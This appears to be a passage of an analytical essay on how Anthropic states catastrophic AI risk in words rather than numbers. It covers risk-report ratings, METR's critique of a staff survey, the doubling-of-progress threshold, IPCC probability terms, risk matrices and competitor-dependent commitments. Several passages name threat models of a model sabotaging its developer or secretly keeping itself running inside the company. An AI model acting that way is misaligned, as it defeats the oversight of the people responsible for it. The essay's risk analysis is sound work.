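| Threat | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up progress dangerously | Very low |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

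Neither the policy nor the report's summary gives a probability or a time period for these terms. The report uses examples to explain the likelihood of sabotage. If people closely reviewed all of a model's technical work, and the model could not do complex tasks reliably, Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely did such work with very little oversight, catastrophic sabotage would be "highly plausible".

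Anthropic is more precise about severity. It is mainly concerned with sabotage that would make a global catastrophe much more likely, for instance by 50%. Suppose the existing chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 2% per year, so successful sabotage would raise it to 3%. If "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of such sabotage, the expected number of deaths is

$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 8.2 \times 10^{9} = 82{,}000$$

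If "very low" means 1 in a million, the figure is 82 deaths a year. (The 2% and both readings of "very low" are invented.) The common limit on individual risk would allow 8,200 deaths a year. Both readings fit the words "very low but not negligible", although one is ten times over that limit and the other is far below it.

Anthropic's ratings of the danger from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, have changed over time:

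| Document | Rating |
|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Update on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Low |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic (2025) published the pilot report before the new policy existed. The April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still described the risk as "very low" although it had risen, so Anthropic had to add a comparison to show the change. Anthropic used "low" in the Mythos 5 system card, before the August report.

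Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating in August to recent cybersecurity incidents. The company said it did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. The policy attaches no consequence to the step from "very low" to "low", so the change shows that Anthropic is more worried, but not how much more, or how much further the risk could rise before the company would act differently.

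Anthropic also later raised its February rating of the risk of weapons misuse from "very low" to "low". It had listed automatic filters among its protections, but they were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. With a numerical estimate, it could also have shown how much the missing filters raised the risk.

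### METR's review of the verdict on automated research

METR examined the February verdict on automated research and found the report's evidence inadequate to support it. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

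An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous answer could not show that the risk was "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the employees had first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and afterwards wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also criticised the survey's wording, which presented the survey as a way of ruling a threshold in or out and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

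Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research. A further objection was that research could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report, which shows that a conclusion can be right even when the published argument for it is weak. The episode is also some evidence that outside review works, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication and did not.

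### A doubling of the rate of progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds does contain a number. The company considers its automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate for reasons that probably include automation.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to

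$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

so a developer whose rate has doubled makes an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. Nor is it enough for researchers to become twice as productive, because doubling the work put into research does not necessarily double the progress that comes out.

The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Automation, rather than extra staff or computers, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The criterion is therefore only partly quantitative. Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

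Anthropic chose a factor of two to represent the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It did not derive the number from an estimate of harm, and the policy gives no calculation to support two over 1.5 or 3.

In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated it as 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In Anthropic's example, this would turn a ninefold yearly gain into a 76-fold one ($9^{1.97} \approx 76$), just short of the 81-fold gain that a factor of two would produce. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both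 organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

A separate METR study of Anthropic's progress up to October also put the rate at about twice its earlier level, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the same example, that range gives a yearly gain of 17-fold to 729-fold, though the conversion is only illustrative because METR measured progress on an index of capabilities. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

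On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statements are compatible because the second concerns a trend rather than that one model.

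Acting on a forecast is a sensible way to handle this uncertainty. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

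Meeting the threshold triggers more ambitious plans for security, testing and record-keeping, but does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. The policy may leave unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. It requires outside review of some reports when a *model* crosses the threshold, but Anthropic reached its finding by judging a *rate of progress*.

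### How people read "unlikely"

People can agree on a word for a risk and still mean different odds by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the sentence.

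The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this by giving its terms fixed meanings. These are some of them:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A fixed scale helps authors more than readers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, so people took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the panel did. Their answers also depended on what they already believed about climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the word in each sentence made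 the answers more consistent and accurate. In 2014, Budescu and other colleagues reported the same pattern in 24 countries.

Anthropic could adopt this method with little effort, but it would need a scale with several more terms below 1%, perhaps one for each factor of ten. The IPCC's lowest category includes both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the first means 82 million expected deaths and the second about eight.

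The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Anthropic did something similar when it called the risk from new weapons "low" but added "substantial uncertainty". Readers can tell from that phrase that the company might be wrong, but not whether the true risk could be twice or a thousand times as high.

### Combining words

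Risk levels stated in words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether these weaker judgements together justify the stronger one depends on whether their evidence is independent.

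In an invented example, a reader starts with even odds of misalignment, and either of two pieces of evidence alone would lower the chance to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the two pieces are independent, together they lower the odds to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%. If both depend on the same test, the chance remains 20%. An author has to choose between these calculations to state the risk as a number, but the choice can go unnoticed when the risk is stated in words.

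In February, Anthropic described eight ways a model might carry out or assist catastrophic sabotage, and labelled its main reasons for reassurance about each as weak, moderate or strong. For a model that secretly keeps running inside the company, it listed one moderate reason and one weak one. Readers can use the labels to find the weakest part of the argument, but they can't add them up to get the total risk from all eight.

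A risk matrix combines words by a fixed rule, which can be wrong. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give a smaller risk the worse rating. The invented matrix near the start of this reference has this flaw. An 11% yearly chance of one death is rated "unacceptable", although the expected number of deaths is only 0.11. A 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths gets the milder rating "reduce", although the expected number is 9, about 80 times as high.

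Cox also found cases in which a matrix is worse than guessing. Imagine a grid with two rows and two columns, in which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and count as high above 0.5. A hazard is a "low" risk if both are low and a "medium" risk if one is high. Now suppose that severe events are rarer, so that

$$\text{probability} = 0.75 - \text{severity}$$

A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a probability of 0.35 counts as low, with an expected harm of 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a probability of 0.15 counts as medium, although its expected harm is only 0.09. On this line, every "medium" hazard has a lower expected harm than every "low" one. This matters for AI because the worst harms are probably also the rarest.

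Cox measured risk by expected harm, so a regulator especially averse to disasters would rank some hazards differently. That aversion would not justify the matrix's ranking in the first example, where the disaster received the lower risk rating. Better-placed borders between categories can prevent some of these errors, but placing them well requires at least rough numbers.

### The case for words

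A number can make a risk seem better understood than it is, as Compton's three in a million did. Anthropic calls the danger from new chemical and biological weapons "inherently uncertain", and after its biology tests it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. If it had published a figure of 0.02%, readers might have quoted the figure and forgotten how Anthropic arrived at it.

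Words also suit a risk that the company can change, but so does a probability that states its conditions, such as the present models and safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He rightly argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. Like a probability, a rating of "low" applies only to a particular date, as the changes in Anthropic's verdicts show.

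False precision is a much stronger reason to avoid single figures than to avoid ranges. If Anthropic thought the chance lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, it could publish that range. The range would look embarrassingly wide, but readers would learn that the company could not rule out a 1% chance, which they cannot learn from "low, with substantial uncertainty".

The defence works best where the evidence supports only a ranking, for example that one model is more dangerous than the last. A developer can then honestly report that the risk has risen, but it needs some idea of how large the risk is before it can claim that the benefits outweigh the risk.

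### Limits that depend on rivals

Anthropic's February report gives both the marginal risk, relative to other developers' systems, and an "absolute" risk, which the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The absolute measure addresses a weakness in the marginal one.

Suppose there would be no risk of a certain kind of attack without AI, and one developer's model creates a 1% chance per year (all numbers here are invented). Attackers can use only one model at a time, so further models add little. The chance is 1.15% with four developers and 1.2% with five. Each of the five can truthfully say that it adds only 0.05 percentage points. Their marginal risks add up to 0.25 points, although together they create the entire 1.2%. If each had a limit of 0.1 points, all five would pass.

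Under Anthropic's absolute measure, each company would have to report 1.2%. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rival models. The company must explain its decision further if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board.

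Anthropic defends this approach as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Leaving the market could increase the danger. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a careful company's model for help with a weapon, and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so 10 get help. If the company withdraws the model and they all turn to a rival whose safeguards stop 80%, 200 get help.

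The example assumes that people the careful company refuses give up. If they try the rival instead, 198 of the 990 succeed there, which with the first 10 makes 208 people with the careful company in the market, compared with 200 without it. (These numbers are also invented.) The argument for staying must then depend on the company's other benefits, such as its research or its influence on policy, which are harder to measure.

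Anthropic has made three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
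| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table contains no commitment to delay in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic worries most about this situation, and a pause by one company might achieve least in it, but it is also where the public most needs a firm limit. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so without that information Anthropic would usually be free to continue.

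A limit that depends on rivals also gives a company a reason to believe their safeguards are poor, since that belief makes its own release easier to justify. The company can't inspect those safeguards closely, and each rival may be reasoning in the same way. Regulators rarely allow this argument. The NRC does not let a nuclear plant run less safely because the plant next door is dangerous, and California does not let AI developers disregard dangerous information because a rival's chatbot already provides it.

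OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That minimum falls whenever the least careful company lowers its standards, and OpenAI decides for itself which increases in risk are meaningful.
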